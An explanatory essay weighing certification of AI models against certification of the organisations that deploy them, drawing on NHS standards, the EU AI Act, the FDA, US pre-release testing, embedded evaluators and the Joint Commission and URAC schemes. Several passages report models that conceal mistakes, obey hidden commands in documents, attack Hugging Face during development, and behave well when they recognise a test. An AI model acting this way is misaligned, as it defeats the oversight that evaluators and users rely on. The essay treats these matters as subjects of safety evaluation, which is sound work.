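# Does certifying the organisation that deploys AI, rather than the model, make AI safer?

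## What it means to certify a model or an organisation

Certification of artificial intelligence is a young practice. An outside body can examine an AI product and confirm that it works as its maker claims, or it can examine the organisation that uses the product and confirm that the organisation can choose, supervise and monitor it. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads chest X-rays and moves suspected cancers to the top of the radiologists' queue. The program did well when its maker tested it on many thousands of images, but nobody has yet tried it on this hospital's scanners. Someone also has to decide whether the hospital is fit to use the program, because the maker's tests cannot show who will look at the queue on a Sunday night, whether the radiologists will start to skim the scans that the program ranks low, or who would notice if its accuracy slipped after a software update.

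In England the hospital itself makes that decision, under two National Health Service (NHS) safety standards for digital tools. DCB0129 binds the maker, and DCB0160 binds the organisation that installs the product. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a product needs only one safety case from its maker (the evidence that someone has found and reduced its risks), which every buyer can reuse. The hospital's assessment can't be reused, because it covers the product's risks in that hospital's own circumstances. A hospital can demand the maker's safety case, which is worth reading because, according to the NHS guide for buyers *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, it lists both the precautions built into the product and "transferred" ones, which the maker has left to the hospital. If the maker of the X-ray program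 assumes that a radiologist will still check every low-ranked scan, the program's safety depends on the hospital's radiologists doing so.

Few NHS bodies can show that both halves of this work have been done. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 of them in early 2025, and 178 supplied data, covering 14,747 installations of digital tools. Among installations with information on their safety status, 17.3% had both documents and 70.1% had neither. The count covers all digital tools, not only AI, and a missing document does not prove that a tool hurt anyone. But it does show how easily deploying organisations neglect a duty when no central body checks it. The duty is also weaker than the legal requirement Oskrochi and colleagues describe. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must for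 now only "have regard to" the standards, with a stricter duty likely to follow when they are revised. Focus groups convened for the review named AI governance among the gaps in both standards.

### The terms, and who pays for what

A developer is an organisation that builds or trains an AI model or product. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital, a bank or a school system. One organisation can be both, such as a hospital group that trains its own sepsis alarm. Model evaluation means testing a model or product for capability, reliability and dangerous behaviour, independently of any one user's setting. Local validation means testing the system on the deployer's own data and in its own workflow. It is also a test of software, but only the deployer can arrange it.

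*Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*, a summary by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute of a 2024 report from its working group, defines certification as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, "or its personnel, systems, or products", meets specified standards. A developer that publishes its own test scores has therefore evaluated its model but not certified it. The definition covers very different assurances, so the meaning of a certificate depends on what the certifier examined. Deployer certification is an independent body's finding that a deployer meets a standard for using AI responsibly. American hospitals can now seek one from the Joint Commission, the country's largest hospital accreditor. Its scheme is voluntary and, as the lawyer Tonoc Bonilla (2026) points out, certifies no AI product. In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian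 Health (2026) in New Jersey became the first whole health network to be certified under the scheme.

Such schemes draw on two older practices. In health care, accreditation means that an outside body periodically reviews a whole organisation against published standards. In other industries, the word usually means approving the certifiers themselves. The Joint Commission also certifies single programmes of care within a hospital. According to its *Certification Fact Sheet*, reviewers follow the care of actual patients from one step to the next, look for problems at handovers, and interview and observe staff. Certification lasts two years.

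The other practice uses a management system standard, which prescribes how an organisation manages something, not what results it must reach. ISO 9001 does this for quality and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. A hospital whose X-ray program misses one tumour in ten could in principle hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if it records, reviews and responds to the misses as prescribed. Developers can hold the same certificate, which also covers their management, not their models. The International Organization for Standardization writes these standards but doesn't issue certificates; private auditing firms do.

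| What is under examination | Who examines it | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|
| A model, by evaluation | The developer's staff, outside testers or government institutes | The developer, or public and charitable funds |
| A product, for legal approval | A regulator, an authorised private body or the maker itself | The maker |
| A whole hospital, for accreditation | An accreditor such as the Joint Commission | The hospital |
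| A management system | A private certification firm | The organisation under audit |
| A deployer's use of AI | An outside body such as the Joint Commission | The deployer |

The party being examined generally pays for the examination, except when public or charitable money funds it. The Joint Commission offered rural clinics that joined a pilot a free survey with "no annual or onsite survey fees", which suggests that clinics usually pay such fees. An examiner that depends on this income has some reason not to fail its customers, whether they make AI or use it.

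### Aviation certifies both

Regulators can check both a product and its user, as they do in aviation. Before an airliner enters service, an aviation authority approves its design and issues a type certificate, based on the manufacturer's analyses, ground tests and flight tests. An airline that wants to carry passengers in that aircraft needs a separate operator certificate, which the authority issues after examining the airline's managers, manuals, crew training and maintenance. The pilots hold personal licences, and for a large jet they also need a rating for the particular type, so an experienced Airbus A320 captain needs another rating to fly a Boeing 737.

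Each layer of certification can fail even when another works. The Boeing 737 MAX had its type certificate when two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automated flight-control function repeatedly pushed their noses down. Conversely, the European Union keeps a list of airlines that it bars from its airspace for reasons unrelated to aircraft design, and some of them fly the same Boeing and Airbus types as the airlines it admits.

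How much of this carries over to AI is less certain. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), draws on interviews with experts from aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and other fields. CDEI observed that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, where the state imposes the rules. That is a point in favour of compulsory certificates, but the rarity of accidents alone cannot show which layer of checking prevents them, or whether better engineering does. CDEI also found that certification is consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, since certifiers need settled standards. In July 2023 it thought that voluntary AI schemes might not yet be developed enough to convey trust, and ISO/IEC 42001 was still awaiting approval. Aviation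 also has the advantage that an airliner's design changes slowly and its purpose hardly at all, whereas an AI developer can replace the model behind a product within weeks, and a deployer can put a general-purpose model to uses that its developer never tested.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes a similar legal division. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including AI used in hiring, education and border control, and as a safety component in certain products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. The provider is usually the developer in the sense above, but a company that sells another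 firm's system as its own is also a provider.

The provider has the longer list of duties. Under the amended text, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. It must write instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. It must design the system so that a person can override or stop it, and it must run a quality management system. It must also put the product through a conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that the product meets the Act's requirements, and attach the CE mark to declare that it does.

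The case for looking at deployers begins with the limit on the provider's duties. In its risk management, the provider only has to address risks that it can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. It must consider the training it can expect the deployer to have and the "presumable context" of use. The provider of the X-ray program therefore has to make an informed guess about the hospital, but does not have to visit it.

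The rest falls to the deployer. Under European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- follow the instructions for use, and make sure that any input data under its control suit the system's purpose;
- give the task of oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk;
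- report serious incidents immediately, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

The provider supplies a way to stop the system, and the hospital assigns someone who knows when to use it. A deployer takes on the provider's duties in addition to its own if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns a general system to a high-risk purpose, such as a hospital using a chatbot to sort emergency patients.

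The Act does not certify deployers. Conformity assessment covers only the system, and often no outside body is involved. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, and other providers assess themselves. For AI in regulated products, the outside body's role depends on the law governing the product. Deployers have duties and may be investigated, but no independent body has to find them fit before they start using a system. Some deployers do not know they have duties. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps companies prepare reports encountering the belief that Article 26 "is the vendor's job". This is one adviser's experience and does not show how common the belief is, but it is consistent with the English figures.

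None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for the uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices remain in the second group, so an X-ray program sold as a high-risk medical device would come under the rules in 2028. A system already on the market when its rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For at least the next year, Europe will have no evidence of how well the division works.

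### Three positions

Supporters of certifying the model argue that dangerous flaws arise in development, so a competent examiner should find them there, before the product reaches thousands of users who could not find them on their own. Supporters of certifying the deployer argue that the same product can be safe in one organisation and harmful in another, so checking the product alone is not enough. Critics of certification argue that both kinds of certificate mostly confirm that the right documents exist, and that they may make everyone less watchful.

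Much of the disagreement is about how much harm depends on the deployer, which researchers can measure. If the X-ray program makes much the same errors wherever it runs, and staff everywhere catch about the same share of them, certifying the deployer adds little. If results vary widely between hospitals, approving the model leaves most of the risk unexamined.

People also disagree about what a certificate is evidence of. Certified organisations may be safer because careful organisations are the ones that apply, or because earning the certificate changed how they operate. A patient choosing between two hospitals need not know which explanation is right, but a government considering compulsory certification does, because the requirement will make careless hospitals safer only if earning the certificate changes how they operate.

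There is a case for certifying both the model and the organisation, as in aviation, if each check finds problems that the other misses. An evaluator who tests a model in isolation will not discover that a hospital has nobody on duty to read its warnings, and a reviewer who inspects the hospital will not discover a rare failure in the model. But if the reviewer does little more than confirm that the developer's test report is on file, the second check adds almost nothing to the first.

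## The case for evaluating and approving the model

Suppose the X-ray program is sold to five hundred hospitals and tends to miss tumours behind the heart because its maker trained it on too few examples of them. A competent examiner who tests the program before sale can find the flaw once for all five hundred. Otherwise each hospital has to find it alone, and a hospital that sees perhaps six such tumours a year can hardly tell a flaw from bad luck.

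Supporters of model approval also want the developer, who makes the claims about a product and holds most of the evidence, to bear the burden of proof. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), supports this view and quotes three advocacy groups that objected to leaving that burden to "under-resourced enforcement agencies or afflicted users".

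Some hazards are the same wherever the model runs. If a general-purpose model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, it can do so for any user. If training has taught a model to conceal its mistakes, it will probably conceal them in a bank as well as in a hospital. And if a model follows commands that an attacker has hidden in a document, the attacker can try the same attack on every organisation that uses the model. A careful deployer can limit the damage by restricting what the model may do, but can't remove the flaw from the model.

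Few deployers could find such flaws. Someone looking for deception will want to read the model's chain of thought (the working notes it writes before answering), compare versions saved at different stages of training, and search the records of earlier tests. Customers don't normally get all of that, and a small hospital would have nobody to examine it. The evidence about deployers' skills is mostly indirect. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, which suggests that he did not expect them to manage alone. The gaps in the NHS's safety paperwork also suggest that deployers need help.

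Testers can also give the same tasks to two rival models, or to this year's model and next year's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, has compared models this way since 2023. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations from GPT-4 and an early Claude to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, including Chinese models tested without their makers' involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, so it avoids the conflict of interest that most certifiers have.

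Comparison is harder than such a list suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. She said that evaluators' methods are too inconsistent for easy comparison, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Many developers keep their models' weights secret.

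### How an evaluation leads to a release decision

To assess whether a model could help criminals break into computer networks, evaluators first choose a question that a test can answer, such as whether the model can get into a realistic practice network without human help. The developer should decide before the test which result would change its plans, because a company that has already paid for the training will be tempted to find any result acceptable.

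The testers then try to get the best performance from the model. They give it tools and repeated attempts, and they may use a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, since a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability. They score the attempts using a fixed rule, expert judgement or another AI model, and compare the scores with those of earlier models or human experts.

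If the model crosses the threshold, the testers try to defeat its safeguards, such as the refusals and filters that block dangerous requests. The developer may release a model with a dangerous ability if the safeguards hold up. If they don't, it can delay the release, retrain the model or offer it only to selected customers. Developers usually publish a summary of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model.

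In 2024, in an early example of government testing, the American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, which gave some protection against one team's mistakes. But the institutes only evaluated the model, and Anthropic still decided whether to release it.

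### The American pre-release framework

The June 2026 order moved the United States some way towards approval. Under the White House plan, officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its unfinished model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government helps to choose these partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

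On paper all of this is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the order creates the framework for a workable system but fails to make it mandatory.

The arrangement has since looked less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. By mid-October, the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

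The episode gives supporters of model approval some encouragement, because a government kept powerful models from every user at once, which no scheme for certifying hospitals could do. But outsiders can't repeat a classified test, and a hospital that buys a released model can't find out which tests it passed. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, not whether a model misses tumours.

### Evaluators inside the developers

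Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, thinks this is too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer's own staff may use a model long before release, and that the model could do serious harm inside the company in that time. It gives the example of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which arose too early in development for a final test to catch. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company monitors every place where the model runs.

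METR had already tried a broader kind of review. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, to assess the danger from AI agents working inside the companies.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR fuller access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Six METR employees therefore work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories. The company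 compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks, though those examiners have legal authority and METR is there by invitation.

One published assessment shows that such access can give the public an evaluator's conclusions without much of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers advance faster. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had kept the right to disclose them. They still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

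OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the work, they will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, in training, in tests and in everyday internal use.
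- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lets METR set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. To Mowshowitz this looks a lot like contract work.
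- Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

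Transluce also writes that its access is not comparable to the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

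Under these arrangements, evaluators also inspect the company, for example by checking whether it monitors all its AI agents and how it responds to an alarm. Supporters of model evaluation who accept this partly concede the case for inspecting organisations, which is the basis of deployer certification. But they can reply that only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so it is much easier to put good evaluators inside all of them than inside every hospital and bank.

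### The FDA's route for medical AI

American medicine already has a system for approving products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, with some exceptions, and has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI. Most makers use the 510(k) route, showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A novel device of low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical evidence.

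The FDA would authorise the X-ray program for a stated use, perhaps to move suspected cancers up the queue in adult patients, and the authorisation would apply in every American hospital. The FDA would not have to check who reads the queue. Showing that the program is equivalent to an older product does not necessarily involve a trial in patients, so even this legally binding approval can rest on fairly modest evidence.

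Generative AI fits the system less well. An examiner can test the X-ray program on scans with known diagnoses and count its mistakes. A device that writes a report in free text, or answers whatever a patient asks, may give different responses to the same question, and no list of test questions will cover everything patients ask. It may also depend on a general-purpose model from another company. The rules for such devices were still under debate in October 2026. The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, sent the FDA its proposals on 19 October (*AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). Hospitals have a stake in the outcome because they will have to monitor in use whatever the FDA does not test before sale.

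### Verifiers with a state licence

Some American experts and state lawmakers would rather have private specialists, known as independent verification organisations, check models. The state would set the goals, such as a limit on some risk, and license verifiers that are independent of the industry. Each verifier would write its own technical criteria and apply them to developers that volunteered. A developer that passed would get a seal of approval, and a state could add some protection against lawsuits. Verifiers would withdraw the seal if a model fell below the standard, and the state would revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence.

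This approach is attractive because specialists can revise a test much faster than a legislature can revise a law. Its weakness is that developers could shop around for a lenient verifier. A verifier that needs customers has a reason to be lenient, just as a hospital accreditor does. The remedy depends on state officials noticing that leniency, even though they hired experts to make such judgements for them. Leniency would matter more if verification gave developers legal protection, because a victim of a badly verified model might then find it harder to sue.

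### What a test before release can miss

Critics of model approval doubt that any test can anticipate every setting. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that pre-release audits may not fully capture how a system behaves once people use it in particular contexts. Tests of a model may also miss the effect of the software around it. According to EconoTimes, Solaiman says that an AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that lets it act, and that a weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one.

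How well a model's test results apply after deployment depends on the kind of test. A test of dangerous capability looks for the most that a model can do, so if skilled testers with good tools can't get it to design a weapon, an ordinary user probably can't either. That inference weakens as harnesses improve, so evaluators have to repeat the tests. Reliability depends on the scanners, patients and staff where the model is used, so results can differ between hospitals that use the same model. A supporter of approval can ask for tests in several hospitals and a clear statement of the conditions they covered, but has to admit that some risk remains for the deployer to find.

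Another difficulty is that developers keep changing their models. The FDA partly addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This suits a program that its maker retrains on new scans every few months. It is less useful when a program relies on a general-purpose model and the supplier replaces that model with one that behaves in ways nobody planned for.

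Repeated approval also takes time and money. Commenters warned NTIA that licensing would protect large companies from smaller rivals and could delay the correction of errors. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification for all AI. Many supporters therefore want compulsory approval only for the most capable models or the riskiest uses, and OpenAI told the agency that it favoured licensing for the most capable future models. Few small companies can afford to train such models anyway.

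The most troubling objection is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated, according to excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that such awareness affects how models behave. A good result may therefore mean that the model is safe, or only that it behaves well when it detects a test.

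Evaluators can try to catch a model that behaves well only under examination by making their tests more realistic, studying the model's internal workings and reading records of what it did in ordinary use inside the company. This requires the kind of access that embedded evaluators are now negotiating, so supporters see the problem as a reason to deepen evaluation rather than abandon it. They are right that a hospital has even less chance of spotting such a model. But a hospital sees the model at real work, and its records of errors there could be valuable evidence if it keeps them and shares them.

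### Models that are dangerous in any hands

Holders of this view object that deployer certification does nothing about people who will never apply for a certificate, though they can accept that a well-run hospital uses AI more safely than a badly run one. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a private copy and try to remove its safeguards. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points, but no one can recall the copies already in circulation.

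Certifying customers would also come too late for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began during development, before there were any customers. The argument applies to a small number of very capable models, not to the X-ray program, which would be of little use to a criminal. But if a model could help someone shut down a power grid, certifying every hospital in the country would not make the grid any safer.

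## The case for certifying the organisation that deploys it

A program that sorts chest X-rays harms patients mainly through how a hospital decides to use its results. Supporters of deployer certification point out that the program's maker controls few of those decisions.

The hospital decides how to use the program. If it is short of staff and starts to leave the lowest-ranked scans unread, it creates a new danger without any change to the software. Only the hospital can test the program on its own scanners and patients. It also draws up the rota, which determines whether anyone qualified sees an alarm at three in the morning, and decides who may overrule the program. A doctor who has to explain every override to a manager will soon stop overriding. The hospital holds the records that would reveal a fall in accuracy. It also needs someone with the authority to switch the program off, and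 a plan for getting the scans read afterwards.

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the radiologists' professional body, says that hospitals must do their own tests even on AI products that a regulator has approved. Christoph Wald, who chaired its informatics commission, made this argument about FDA-cleared products in 2024, according to *Radiologists look to vet AI tools* in Becker's Hospital Review. Local testing matters partly because a program's alarms are less reliable where the disease is rarer. Suppose the X-ray program flags 90% of scans that show cancer and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. In a specialist clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, it flags 90 of them and 90 healthy people, so half its alarms are right. In a general hospital where 10 in 1,000 have cancer, it flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so only one alarm in twelve is right.

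The program makes errors at the same rate in both places, but radiologists in the general hospital may soon stop hurrying when it raises an alarm. The American College of Radiology now offers an "AI-error calculator" that uses the disease rate among a practice's own patients to predict what share of alarms will be false. A conscientious maker could include the same predictions in its instructions, but it still wouldn't know how a particular team of radiologists would behave after a month of false alarms.

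A program that passes its local test can also get worse later. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance published in 2025 by the Joint Commission, an American accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), explains why. The data going into a tool can change over time, vendors update their software, and some algorithms continue to learn. The hospital has to monitor the tool because outsiders may not review it consistently once it is in use.

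All this gives deployers a large share of the responsibility, but that alone doesn't justify certifying them. Supporters must also believe that an outsider can tell in a short review whether a hospital is well prepared, and that hospitals will fix the problems the reviewer finds. The NHS's missing safety paperwork is a sign of neglect, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would spot the neglect that matters.

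### Readiness in general and readiness for one system

A reviewer first needs to know what to look for. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose an answer that they call Institutional Alignment Readiness. All three work at a research centre in the Philippine education department, and they developed the framework from two AI projects in a large public school system, which they don't name. It is meant to settle whether a given institution is ready to deploy a given system at a given scale, and it has five dimensions:

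- **Institutional and operational compatibility:** whether someone has the authority to approve, pilot or refuse the system, and whether it fits the working day and the calendar of the staff who will use it.
- **Data ecosystem maturity:** whether the institution can collect and share data that represent the people the system will assess.
- **Human oversight capacity:** whether qualified reviewers are available, can overrule the system, and have somewhere to send the people it flags.
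- **Fiscal sustainability:** whether there is money for maintenance and retraining once the pilot ends.
- **Regulatory alignment readiness:** whether the institution has settled consent, privacy and the legal basis for sharing data, and whether people can contest a result.

One of the two projects estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team collected data and built an early model within two months. Collecting data from more schools took over six further months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access and work around the school year. About a dozen schools have used the system. Before it can expand, the team needs more varied data, places to refer children to, and legal arrangements for sharing their health information.

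The other project analyses recordings of pupils reading aloud for signs that they may struggle to learn. The team had abandoned its original idea because the necessary data did not exist. Before allowing wider use, internal reviewers asked for limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, precautions against stigmatising labels, and a plan for continuing the project when the leadership changed. They also set rules on consent and on how long to keep data. Those rules determined which staff could lawfully see the scores and therefore who could check the system's output.

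Legara and colleagues have an assessor use the five dimensions to place a system at one of four stages: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. They don't combine the dimensions into a score. A doubt about whether the institution may lawfully share the data could stop a project, whereas a project with too little staff training might still go ahead as a pilot with tighter safeguards.

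The paper offers the cases as grounded examples, "not as proof of a validated theory", and calls for independent teams to repeat the work in other sectors and countries before anyone adopts the framework as a general instrument. That caution is justified, because both projects stalled and nobody found out what would have happened if the schools had pressed ahead unprepared. The cases therefore provide no evidence that gaps in an institution hurt children, though they are decent evidence that such gaps delay AI. Legara and colleagues also claim that each dimension is independently necessary, but two stalled projects can't establish that. One obstacle, the narrow range of schools behind the photographs, was partly a weakness of the model, and a competent outside evaluator could have found it by asking where the photographs came from.

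Their most useful idea is to distinguish being ready for AI in general from being ready for a particular system. A hospital might have an AI committee, a written policy and well-trained staff, but no radiologist on Sunday nights to act on alarms from a program that reads X-rays. The same hospital could be ready for a program that drafts discharge letters. A certificate for the whole organisation mostly attests to general readiness. Defenders of these certificates can reply that a hospital with a sound general process will notice the Sunday gap before it buys the X-ray program. That's plausible, and the value of the certificates largely depends on whether it's true.

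A reviewer could close the gap by assessing every system separately, but a large hospital group would need many reviews, and a software update could make any of them out of date. The reviewer would still see only what the hospital does. Legara and colleagues suggest assessing the provider as well, to check that it can retrain the system, support audits and respond to incidents.

### What the Joint Commission reviews

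To award its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certificate, launched in June 2026, the Joint Commission examines an organisation's general process and then tests it on a sample. Any health care organisation may apply, even one that the Joint Commission doesn't accredit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The standards cover five areas: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and evaluating safety and performance; and transparency, education and training. A few days before the launch, CHAI published playbooks that show applicants how to meet the standards.

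The certificate doesn't approve any product, and according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, it doesn't evaluate "appropriate use cases" either. That is awkward because the argument for inspecting deployers starts with how they choose to use AI. A reviewer can ask how a hospital decided to use the X-ray program to sort its queue, but certification doesn't mean the decision was sound.

In Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), Joel Klein, the chief digital officer of Hackensack Meridian Health, described the first successful review. The reviewer picks a tool from the organisation's inventory and asks to see everything connected with it. The Joint Commission calls this method a tracer and also uses it in its ordinary hospital surveys. At Hackensack Meridian, the reviewer asked to see the vendor's contract, the data the network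 had used to evaluate the tool, its process for introducing the tool and its assessment of the risks. The reviewer picked a long, heavily negotiated contract with one of the network's biggest corporate partners, then questioned the people who used the tool. One emergency nurse explained that staff treat the tool's output as another data point, like a white blood cell count.

Talking to staff is much better than reading a policy. In a few minutes of conversation, an examiner may learn that a nurse obeys the program without question or has never heard of it. But Klein is describing an examination that his organisation passed.

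The method also relies on the inventory being complete. If doctors paste patients' notes into a chatbot that nobody has registered, the reviewer can't pick it for a tracer and will hear about it only if someone mentions it. The Joint Commission's president, Jonathan Perlin, said at the launch that more than 80% of physicians use AI professionally, as 24x7 Magazine reported. Hospitals are unlikely to have listed all of those tools.

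Applicants have a lot of freedom in how they meet the standards. William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that people had asked whether the AI in a hospital's washing machines needed to go through governance. He answered "It's up to you", though he would leave out the washing machine and include the CT scanner. The Joint Commission had thought of being more specific about who should sit on a governance body, but dropped the idea after considering small clinics, where the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler and draw blood.

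That was probably the right decision for a clinic in rural Oklahoma, which could never fill seven specialist posts to vet one ultrasound machine. But it means that two certified organisations may have quite different safeguards, and a patient can't tell them apart by the certificate. One might have a data scientist who checks the X-ray program every week, and the other a manager who reads the vendor's dashboard when there is time.

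A certificate's duration also matters because a hospital can replace its AI tools much faster than its buildings or surgeons. The Joint Commission's certificates for programmes of care last two years. Neither Fierce Healthcare's report of the launch nor Hackensack Meridian Health's announcement gives an expiry date for the AI certificate or the grounds for withdrawing it. If it also lasts two years, a hospital could replace every tool the reviewer traced before the next review.

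### URAC's two tracks

URAC, another American accreditor, offers accreditation to both users and developers of AI, with separate modules for each. According to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, reviewers look at risk management, business management and performance monitoring. URAC made its first awards in August 2026, to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. According to HIT Consultant, the review examines how an organisation manages AI in daily work rather than the code in isolation.

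Offering both tracks makes sense, because a hospital that builds its own sepsis alarm needs to both build it and use it well. But having two tracks can confuse buyers, who have to find out whether a company with URAC's seal on its website earned it for how it uses AI or for how it makes AI.

URAC says its accreditation affirms that an organisation follows URAC's standards for process and governance, and does not certify that an AI system is safe or effective. But its marketing to developers is less careful. URAC's *Health Care AI* lists faster sales through "third-party validation of safety and trustworthiness" among the benefits. A hospital's purchasing manager could easily take that to mean that someone had tested the product.

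URAC also hopes to interest lawmakers. In *URAC AIHC Accreditation Development and Standards*, a presentation published by the National Council of Insurance Legislators, Griffin (2026) notes that 38 American states enacted AI measures in 2025 and warns of conflicting standards. Accreditation is attractive because one national review could, in principle, satisfy many states. So far, accreditation doesn't relieve anyone of a legal duty, since URAC states that it does not certify compliance with the law.

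### The radiologists' scheme

The American College of Radiology (ACR) is preparing a narrower scheme, which will accredit only radiology facilities. It was announced in December 2026, and ten pilot sites will try it in early 2027. The ACR will assess governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring of performance (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). The scheme covers AI that the FDA regulates and some that it doesn't.

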